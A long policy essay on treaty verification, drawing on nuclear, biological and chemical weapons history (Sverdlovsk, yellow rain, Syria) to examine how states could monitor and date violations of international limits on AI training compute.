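In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never reached agreement on inspections. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

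Science could not have settled the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that seismographs left 70 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have had about a 20 percent chance of including at least one test site, and seven about 42 percent. Whether a 20 percent chance was enough to deter cheating depended on how much a country could gain from a few secret tests and how much it feared exposure.

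Daley uses the dispute, along with Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. One technical argument at the time was about cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a cheater could dig the cavity, contain the blast and hide the other signs. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences for a cheater who was caught.

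Daley expects the same contest over any cap on training compute. Engineers can estimate how large a training run could go undetected, but politicians have to decide whether to accept that risk. Some objections will expose real defects, while others will come from people who want no agreement and can always describe another way to cheat.

### What makes a technology hard to inspect

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies along two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Monitors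 need to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and doing so reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is also highly integrated.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapon technologies as low or high on each dimension and checked their list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time, which made 29 cases in total. For each case, they asked whether governments had reached an agreement, how they monitored it, and whether fears about undetected cheating or exposed secrets had shaped the talks.

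| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What governments managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Limits with few monitoring problems |
| Distinguishable, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Often limits, which they checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Sometimes narrow bans or intrusive inspections |
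| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons | Almost nothing |

The number of uses a technology has affects whether rivals will accept inspections of it. In nuclear power, the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and only inspectors can tell which. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how. But an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft, and West Germany accepted inspections.

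By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the inspections needed to try might expose too much sensitive information.

Missiles became easier to limit, but the reason is disputed. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, while the talks of the early 1970s succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos from pads that looked like those used for spacecraft. Both changes happened within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

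Biotechnology has become harder to control. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the category they consider worst for arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of their cases because it is not itself a weapon, but they expect it to end up in the worst category too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI except deep in the code, and both armies and businesses will use it for almost everything. They suggest that governments restrict harmful acts instead of the technology itself, although the victim then learns of a violation only after the damage. Five technologies are few to generalise from, and Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves.

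The prediction also fits AI software better than it fits the computers used for training. Daley places those computers between missiles and biotechnology. Outsiders can track a large cluster's building, power supply and chips, which is rather like counting missile silos. But the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and an intelligence agency, and finding out what it computes is closer to inspecting the fermenter.

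### Germ weapons and the search for a protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Inspections can be both too weak to reassure one side and too intrusive for the other. Governments also quarrelled over export controls, which some poorer members saw as barriers to peaceful biotechnology.

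The members returned to verification in earnest only in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group's August 2026 session made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. The group's draft had reached its seventh revision by 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

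The group began its last week of negotiations on 7 December with its report still not agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations then go to a review conference in 2027. More than 25 years after the protocol failed, the main proposal on verification is to create another group to discuss it. In August, delegates were still arguing about what that group should discuss and whether anything it produced could be legally binding, according to CBW Events.

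President Trump proposed a different approach in September 2025, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention. The US government has published few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes what such a system could do without anyone entering a laboratory. It could translate and compare the reports that members file each year, then check them against purchases, patents and scientific papers. If a laboratory that normally publishes a lot suddenly stopped, the software could flag it for a human analyst, who might suggest asking its government for an explanation.

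According to the convention's 2025 annual report, 74 of the 113 members that filed reports restricted access to their filings. A system trained on public reports would therefore cover only 39 countries, and would probably raise the most questions about the most open ones. Members would also argue about who runs the software, and a cheater could submit false data. *Georgetown Security Studies Review* recommends a voluntary one-year trial and treats the output as leads, not verdicts. Such a system could help members decide which questions to ask, but it can't give anyone the right to visit a laboratory.

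### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and a permanent organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check the declarations. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed. Chemical companies helped shape the rules and won protection for their trade secrets.

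Routine inspectors visit declared sites, so they are poorly placed to find what a member leaves out of its declaration, as Syria did. For undeclared sites, the convention lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection". The organisation's executive council can stop one by a three-quarters vote. Otherwise, the accused country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, though it can delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive. It can also cover equipment and switch off computers unrelated to chemical weapons.

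Members have reasons for never having requested one. A request is a public accusation, it may expose the spy who supplied the tip, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost thirty years without a request, a cheater has reason to doubt that anyone will make one.

An AI agreement could remove some of the stigma by giving each side a fixed number of inspections and expecting it to use them. The New START treaty of 2010 did this, allowing the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Inspectors would also have to arrive sooner, because an engineer can delete a model's files within minutes, while chemicals leave traces that can be sampled days later. Thousands of chips are harder to remove, so inspectors who arrive late might still find the cluster but not learn what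 it had been used for.

### Why better monitoring can make things worse

Daley doubts that better instruments would solve the problem by letting monitors learn more from less access. Daley's example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check the size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. These would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

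Aggregate figures can also expose secrets. A series of reports that a laboratory stayed within the rules may reveal the timing of its experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, the reports may reveal when its next model is due. The host also has to consider what a rival could work out from stored data using the AI available five years later.

Daley argues that these fears reinforce themselves. A government afraid of spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government more afraid. Such doubt already exists in the United States. Asked about pausing dangerous AI, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without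 Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

In the numerical example, better detection can break a deal. Suppose that A detects cheating with a probability of 0.2 a quarter and that its inspections make a conflict worth 16 to it. The deal holds because it requires a detection probability of only 0.17. A new analysis system then raises the probability to 0.6, but it also extracts so much from the data that a conflict becomes worth 18 to A. The deal now requires 0.72, so it fails even though A is three times as likely to detect cheating.

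This doesn't have to happen. If the system had raised the value of a conflict only to 17, the deal would have needed 0.30 and would have become safer. Daley describes a loop that designers can slow but not stop, and offers no measurements showing which case is more likely for AI.

### Proving compliance without showing the work

Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspections to a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons programs, was supposed to work roughly like this, but the CIA infiltrated it. For AI, a machine might do part of the third party's job. Daley wants monitoring channels to be "filterable", so the host can check what they collect, keep and pass on without trusting an inspector's discretion.

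*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines one arrangement, with special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. A check could run like this:

1. A device computes a fingerprint of the data that passes through a cluster and sends only the fingerprint to the rival. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
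2. Monitors later choose some stretches of time at random.
3. The host loads the original data for those stretches into the shared data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, repeat the calculations and report only whether they were permitted.

If forbidden work took up 1 percent of the stretches, checking 300 of them at random would catch at least one forbidden stretch about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The host could keep its model and data from the rival throughout.

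Fingerprints would also help date a violation. In the earlier example of a cap that falls in January 2030, the developer might claim to have trained the oversized model in 2029. If the rival holds matching fingerprints from 2029, the claim is true. If the cluster had a working device in 2029 and no fingerprint matches, the developer did not train the model there that year.

Each side would still worry about who built the devices. A chip that one country designs could hide a transmitter, or a flaw that lets the chip's owner forge the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor both sides trust. Even a device with no hidden functions or flaws reveals when a cluster is busy. *Verification for International AI Governance* is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other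 mobile equipment, where it expects severe political obstacles.

Support for such tools is growing in both countries. Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to back work on tools for pacing AI, according to amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University institute, that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or its data. This works best for showing what a declared model did, and it is much harder to prove that no second, undeclared model exists.

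### Testing together before agreeing

Rivals can test monitoring methods before they agree on any limit. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped settle arguments about how accurately each side could measure the other's tests, and a treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force two years later.

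Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods later used in the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes too fast for that, so Daley proposes short, repeated trials of what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Specialists would also try to defeat the methods and publish their conclusions, but not instructions for cheating. If both sides trusted the specialists, opponents would find it harder to invent a new technical doubt whenever an agreement was close.

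*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests an easier first step, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased AI is. Neither would have to let anyone in, and each could check the other's list of data centres against its own satellite images.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, offers a broader set of options. It starts by turning general goals into claims that someone can check. "We are not building superintelligence" is too vague to test, but "this cluster ran no training above 10²⁴ FLOP in March" is not. It then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The examples below illustrate how these might differ.

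| Approach | Possible example | What the host might expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Auditors who work inside a laboratory | The most, because people notice things outside their task | Work that the host keeps away from them |
| Proof | A cryptographic proof that a run stayed under a cap | The least, if the software is sound | Computations that the host never submits |
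| Infrastructure | Recording devices in data centres | Patterns of use, or more if someone tampers with a device | Chips without a device |

Shih and colleagues say the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes could stop monitoring before technical limits do.

None of the three approaches covers a building that the host has never declared. For that, the parties would need something like a challenge inspection, though inspectors could be limited to counting the chips and checking their serial numbers against the sales records, without seeing a screen. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect, because even the number of chips there may be secret. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not easy access to military bases. Coe and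 Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that Iran would probably have refused anything more and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. But if an AI agreement treated military data centres the same way, a cheater would know to put its chips there.

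## Weighing evidence that is ambiguous or years late

When inspectors can't enter a suspect site, governments have to rely on evidence from outside it, such as a cluster of deaths, a refugee's story or a sample nobody can trace. They have had to do this several times under the bans on biological and chemical weapons. In the biggest case, the suspicion was right, but confirming it took more than a decade. In another, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but the material it cited as evidence was probably produced by bees.

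### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union already had a germ weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and its leaders then enlarged it. In 1973 and 1974 they created Biopreparat, which made real vaccines and drugs as cover for weapons research. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head in the late 1980s, estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the programme by then. Researchers at an army institute near Moscow made weapons out of smallpox and Ebola, according to *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, a *Science* article reprinted by Portside.

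American newspapers published leaks about suspicious Soviet plants as early as 1975, the year the convention came into force. The leaks rested largely on satellite photographs, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons plant from above.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Health officials blamed meat from infected cattle, and the KGB took the hospital records. That autumn a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident at a germ weapons plant. In March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet government what had happened, and it replied that people had eaten bad meat.

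The Soviet explanation of tainted meat was possible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock around the Urals and people who eat infected meat can die of it. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States presenting a detailed account, in which 79 of 96 patients had intestinal anthrax and the source was contaminated cattle feed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons for decades, found the account plausible, but American intelligence agencies did not. Neither side had the autopsy results, which would have shown whether the victims had swallowed the spores or inhaled them.

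The next evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and explained the organisation's purpose. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes, where their hosts kept them away from some equipment and gave false explanations for the rest. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described the whole programme. That May, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told a newspaper that the military had caused it. Russia admitted in a filing to the United Nations the same year that offensive work had continued until March 1992.

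Yeltsin admitted the accident without explaining how it had happened, and scientists worked that out afterwards. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. In 1993 they and two colleagues published the results. The worst damage was in the chest, around the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, because the victims had inhaled the spores.

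Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team in 1992 and again in 1993. They asked survivors and families where each patient had been during the day in early April 1979 and mapped the answers. Most patients had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April but not on the other days that could explain the first illnesses. A few patients were reservists whose course at a neighbouring base had begun on 2 April. The team published its reconstruction in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

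Alibek's memoir puts the accident on the previous Friday. He had heard from colleagues that a technician had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machines without one. As an insider, Alibek could explain the cause, but the weather archive gave a better date. The bacteria themselves would have proved little, because when geneticists sequenced the strain from old autopsy tissue in 2016, it resembled natural strains and showed no sign of engineering.

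Suspicion of Russia has continued. Portside recounts that the US State Department concluded in April 2024 that Russia has an offensive programme. A former American official says there is no uncertainty about this, but the evidence is mostly secret. The public evidence is satellite images of building work at the old virus institute, including a high-containment laboratory. Russia says the work is for defence, and a defensive programme would also need such a laboratory.

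### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people vomited, bled and died. Similar stories came from Cambodia. A laboratory in Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. American officials believed these poisons did not occur there naturally and concluded that the Soviet Union was supplying them to its allies.

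Under a microscope, however, the yellow spots turned out to be mostly pollen grains with their contents digested. Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large groups and defecate while flying too high for people on the ground to notice them. The researchers were caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in 1976 and also attributed it to bees. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples from the alleged attacks and failed to repeat the Minnesota result.

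The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records and judged that the evidence, taken together, supported the claim of attacks. The bees explain the spots but not the deaths, which may have had other causes, including disease and ordinary weapons. Most scientists who have studied the samples regard the toxin charge as a mistake.

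In these cases, the accuser's record was a poor guide to whether an accusation was true. The American government made both accusations against the Soviet Union at about the same time, and it was broadly right about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and probably wrong about yellow rain. Meselson, the best-known critic of the government's claims, was probably right that yellow rain was bee feces, but he at first gave too much credit to the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

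### Syria's declaration and what it left out

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city investigating earlier reports, and within four weeks they confirmed that someone had used sarin. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect for Syria on 14 October. Syria declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. By 2014 ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction.

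Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they have raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

Attacks also continued, with sarin and with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is banned when used as a weapon. An OPCW fact-finding mission could report whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. From 2015, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations could name those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to set up an attribution team within the organization, which began work a year later.

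The team's first report appeared in April 2020 and covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. For one attack, it gave the time as about six in the morning and identified the type of aircraft, the brigade, the airbase and the model of bomb, according to a passage quoted in Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020). The team took longer to name a culprit in later reports, needing 3.2 years from the attack for Saraqib, 4.8 for Douma, and 8.5 for Marea, where it blamed the Islamic State group instead of the government.

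In its fifth report, the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a cave hospital in Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom it could name (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW published the report in January, more than nine years after the attack. The investigators had 53 witness statements, more than 15,600 files and the cylinder itself, which the OPCW had kept on its premises since April 2017. Laboratories studied the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and the remains of its brass valve, partly to test whether someone had staged the scene.

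Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. They now have information about more than 100 places that may have belonged to the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 and found chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. By June the government had also given them more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

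Some evidence has disappeared in the meantime. An undeclared store of 75 cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo, and Israeli aircraft bombed known stocks after the change of government. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not believe a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Katoub put the number at more than 70, at three sites, according to Ynetnews' *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons found, including sarin components*. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs are the type that aircraft dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets are the type that hit Ghouta. In June Syria amended its declaration to include these weapons, another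 production facility and a nerve agent ingredient. Inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs in August and found more suspected equipment in early November, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

A British diplomat told the Security Council that the find disproves Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The find proves that the declaration was false. It is weaker evidence of production after 2014, because the bombs and rockets were empty, as the American delegate noted in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), and Syria could have made them earlier. If Syria made them before 14 October 2013, making them did not break the convention, but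 hiding them afterwards did. The documents may eventually show when each batch was made. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better proof that the government could still mount a chemical attack.

| Case | Date of the act | First suspicion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ programme | Throughout the ban, from March 1975 | 1975 | Defector's account in 1989, Russian admission in 1992 |
| Sverdlovsk leak | 2 April 1979 | Autumn 1979 | Admission in 1992, reconstruction in 1993 and 1994 |
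| Yellow rain | Alleged from the mid-1970s | Late 1970s, formal accusation in 1981 | None |
| Syria's false declaration | From October 2013 | 2014 | May 2026 |
| Ltamenah attacks | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 2017 | April 2020 |
| Kafr Zeita attack | 1 October 2016 | By April 2017 | January 2026 |

For the last two rows, "proof" means reasonable grounds to believe, the standard the attribution team uses. The Kafr Zeita attack took nine years to prove, but its date was never in doubt because the victims knew the day and roughly the hour. The hidden bombs have no such date, and the Soviet programme had none until its own staff described it. A secret AI project would be hard to date, like the bombs, unless its model did visible damage.

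### How far one clue should move an estimate

Analysts can weigh ambiguous or late evidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new information arrives. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is running a forbidden AI project at 10 percent. Its analysts then notice that a group of well-known researchers in the rival country has stopped publishing. They believe this would happen in 60 percent of violations but also in 15 percent of innocent cases, for instance because a company has hired the group for commercial work.

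Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 100 of them there is a violation, and in 60 of those the researchers go quiet. In the other 900 there is no violation, but the researchers still go quiet in 135. So the analysts would see the indicator 195 times, and in 60 of these cases, or 31 percent, there would be a violation. In symbols,

P(violation | indicator) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

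Odds make it easier to update on further evidence. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The indicator is four times as common in violations as in innocent cases (0.6/0.15), so it multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9. A second, independent indicator of the same strength, such as unexplained purchases of cooling equipment, multiplies them by four again, giving 16 to 9, or a 64 percent chance.

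The first estimate has a large effect on the last one.

| Chance of violation before any evidence | After one indicator | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% |

Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same two indicators and still put the probability of a violation at 14 and 87 percent. An ally that trusts the accused state will ask for more evidence than a rival that never trusted it, and more surveillance of the same quality will bring their estimates together only slowly.

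The analysts should also lower their estimate when they look for an indicator and don't find it. If the researchers keep publishing, the chance of a violation falls from 10 to about 5 percent. American analysts didn't make this adjustment when they assessed Iraq before the 2003 war.

The weakest number in such a calculation is usually the 15 percent, since people who look for violations collect suspicious cases and seldom count innocent ones. In the yellow rain case, for example, American officials treated yellow spots and mould toxins as rare in the absence of an attack. If bees leave such spots in the same forests every year, the spots are about as likely without an attack as with one and should hardly change the estimate. The Sverdlovsk map was strong evidence because bad meat, though it could have caused an anthrax outbreak, would hardly ever have produced a line of victims running downwind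 from a germ laboratory.

### Clues that come from the same source

The jump from 31 to 64 percent depends on the two indicators being independent both among innocent cases and among violations, so that within either group, seeing the first does not make the second more likely. But suspicious facts often have a common cause. If a company has hired the researchers to build a large commercial model, that explains both their silence and the cooling equipment.

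Suppose that when the researchers have gone quiet, the purchases show up in 50 percent of innocent cases, instead of 15 percent, and in 80 percent of violations. The purchases are then only 1.6 times as common in violations, so seeing them raises the estimate from 31 to about 42 percent. If the second indicator only repeats the information in the first, the estimate stays at 31 percent.

It is easy to miss that several reports repeat one person's account. A defector may talk to British intelligence, which tells the Americans, while a newspaper hears the story from both. An official who reads all three reports may think that three sources agree. Critics of the yellow rain charge raised a related objection, that refugees in the same camp had heard one another's stories before anyone interviewed them. Heat images and electricity bills for one data centre also overlap, since both mainly show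 that the chips were busy.

The evidence from Sverdlovsk is convincing because it came from people and archives that had little to do with each other. Pathologists had the tissue, families remembered where the dead had been working, vets knew where sheep had died, and the weather office had recorded the wind long before anyone suspected it would matter. A forger would have had to corrupt all of these sources. Analysts can check for the same independence by recording who first observed each piece of evidence and how it reached them, and by counting reports with the same origin as one.

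### Preparing evidence before anyone needs it

Monitors can do some of this work at the start of an agreement, before either side has accused the other. The most useful step is to record how often laboratories normally stop publishing, data centres lose power or buy extra chillers, and honest developers misreport the size of a training run. These records would replace the guessed 15 percent with a measured figure. Governments could also agree on the figures more easily before they know whose case the figures will weaken.

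Samples taken at the start of an agreement are similarly useful. Before the OPCW destroyed Syria's declared stockpile, laboratories analysed one of the ingredients of its sarin. After the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, investigators compared impurities in the sarin with those records and concluded that the ingredient had most likely come from Syria's stockpile. The AI equivalent would be to keep copies or fingerprints of every large model that exists when the agreement begins, so that a developer can't later pass off a new model as an old one.

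Records also need protection from the people they may incriminate. At Sverdlovsk, the autopsy material survived only because two doctors disobeyed. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests that biological laboratories could use shared digital ledgers, which show when someone created or changed a record and make later tampering evident. The study notes that nobody has yet used these tools for reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, and that even information about who made a record and when can be sensitive. Ledgers also don't prevent someone from entering false information in the first place.

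A rule about how long developers must keep their logs would make missing logs stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose monitors ask for records from six years ago and the developer has none. Perhaps 60 percent of violators would have destroyed theirs, but without a rule, perhaps half of honest developers would have deleted theirs too. If monitors had put the chance of a violation at 10 percent, the missing records would raise it only to about 12 percent. If a rule required everyone to keep such records and only 5 percent of honest developers failed to, the missing records would raise it to about 57 percent.

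Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. The OPCW's attribution team establishes facts that connect an act to a person or unit, but only the member states can declare that a state has violated the convention. The team also keeps a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample and when, so that courts can use its files later. In the yellow rain case, by contrast, a secretary of state announced a conclusion based on a handful of samples, and his government then had to defend it.

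Separation doesn't end political disputes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that Syria and Russia called the attribution team illegal and said the Douma attack was staged. Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the organisation's earlier fact-finding report on Douma, and a leaked engineering assessment suggested that someone had placed the gas cylinders by hand. The attribution team later tested several staging theories and found no support for them. Critics would have had fewer grounds for objection if the fact-finding report had described the internal dissent and the reasons for rejecting it. Even after the discoveries of 2026, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had discredited itself long ago.

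Investigators should state their confidence in each conclusion separately. They might be nearly certain that a model exceeded the cap, fairly confident that its developers trained it after the agreement began, and unsure whether the government knew. A single verdict of "violation" hides those differences, which affect what response is appropriate. Giving confidence as a percentage helps, because "reasonable grounds" may mean 60 percent to one reader and 95 percent to another.

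Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, propose grades in place of a yes-or-no verdict for biological laboratories. Inspectors would score a laboratory from 1 (low risk) to 4 on technical risk, oversight by its leaders, negligence and transparency, then average the scores. A high average would justify an investigation without accusing anyone of building a weapon. This avoids having to prove intent, which is often impossible. But averaging can hide the most important finding. A laboratory that makes a dangerous germ without any justification, but scores perfectly on everything else, averages 1.75, close to the second-safest grade. The four scores also overlap, since a secretive laboratory will score badly on transparency and probably on record-keeping too. A company merely protecting trade secrets could score badly for the same reason.

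### Which AI records can establish a date

Dating a training run afterwards means finding the earliest and the latest time at which it could have taken place. Few records provide both.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date stamp on the model file | Nothing reliable | Anyone with the file can change the date |
| The model's internal numbers | Nothing about the date by themselves | Two runs years apart can give the same result |
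| The developer's own logs | The order of events, if the logs are honest | The developer can rewrite them |
| Fingerprint lodged with the other side | The data existed by that day | The developer may have created the data much earlier |
| Copy obtained by an outsider | The model existed by that day | The outsider may misstate when the copy arrived |
| Events that the model knows about | Some training happened after them | A short later run may have added them |
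| Meter readings from an independent power company | When the chips were busy | Permitted work uses power too |

Developers can make their logs harder to rewrite by chaining the entries. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A developer that controls the whole log can still write a new chain from the beginning. But if it has to send its rival the latest fingerprint every week, a rewritten chain will no longer match the fingerprints already sent. The rival can then establish, to within a week, when each entry joined the log.

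An entry may still describe a run that finished long before. To rule this out, monitors could issue an unpredictable number each morning and require any run that starts that day to use it in setting the model's initial random values. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so a run that really began from those values can't have started before that day. Monitors would check that it did begin from them by repeating its first training steps and comparing the results.

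These methods date work on declared chips. For a hidden cluster, investigators would have to infer the date from records kept for other purposes. In the earlier example, a cap falls in January 2030 and an oversized, unreported model turns up a year later. Delivery records show that the chips arrived in June 2029. The power company's readings show two periods of heavy use, from September to November 2029 and from March to May 2030. When investigators ask the model about recent events, its output describes an earthquake in February 2030.

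The developers may have trained the model in the spring of 2030, after the cap fell, which is the obvious reading, or they may have done nearly all the work the previous autumn and then spent a few days in March teaching the model recent news. Power readings can't be used to distinguish these cases if the chips did other work for the rest of the spring. Intermediate copies of the model might reveal when it was trained, if an engineer saved them and someone outside the project could show when they were saved. A model with no knowledge of 2030 would be equally weak evidence for the earlier date, because a developer can make a model look old by training it only on old text.

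## Responding to a suspected violation

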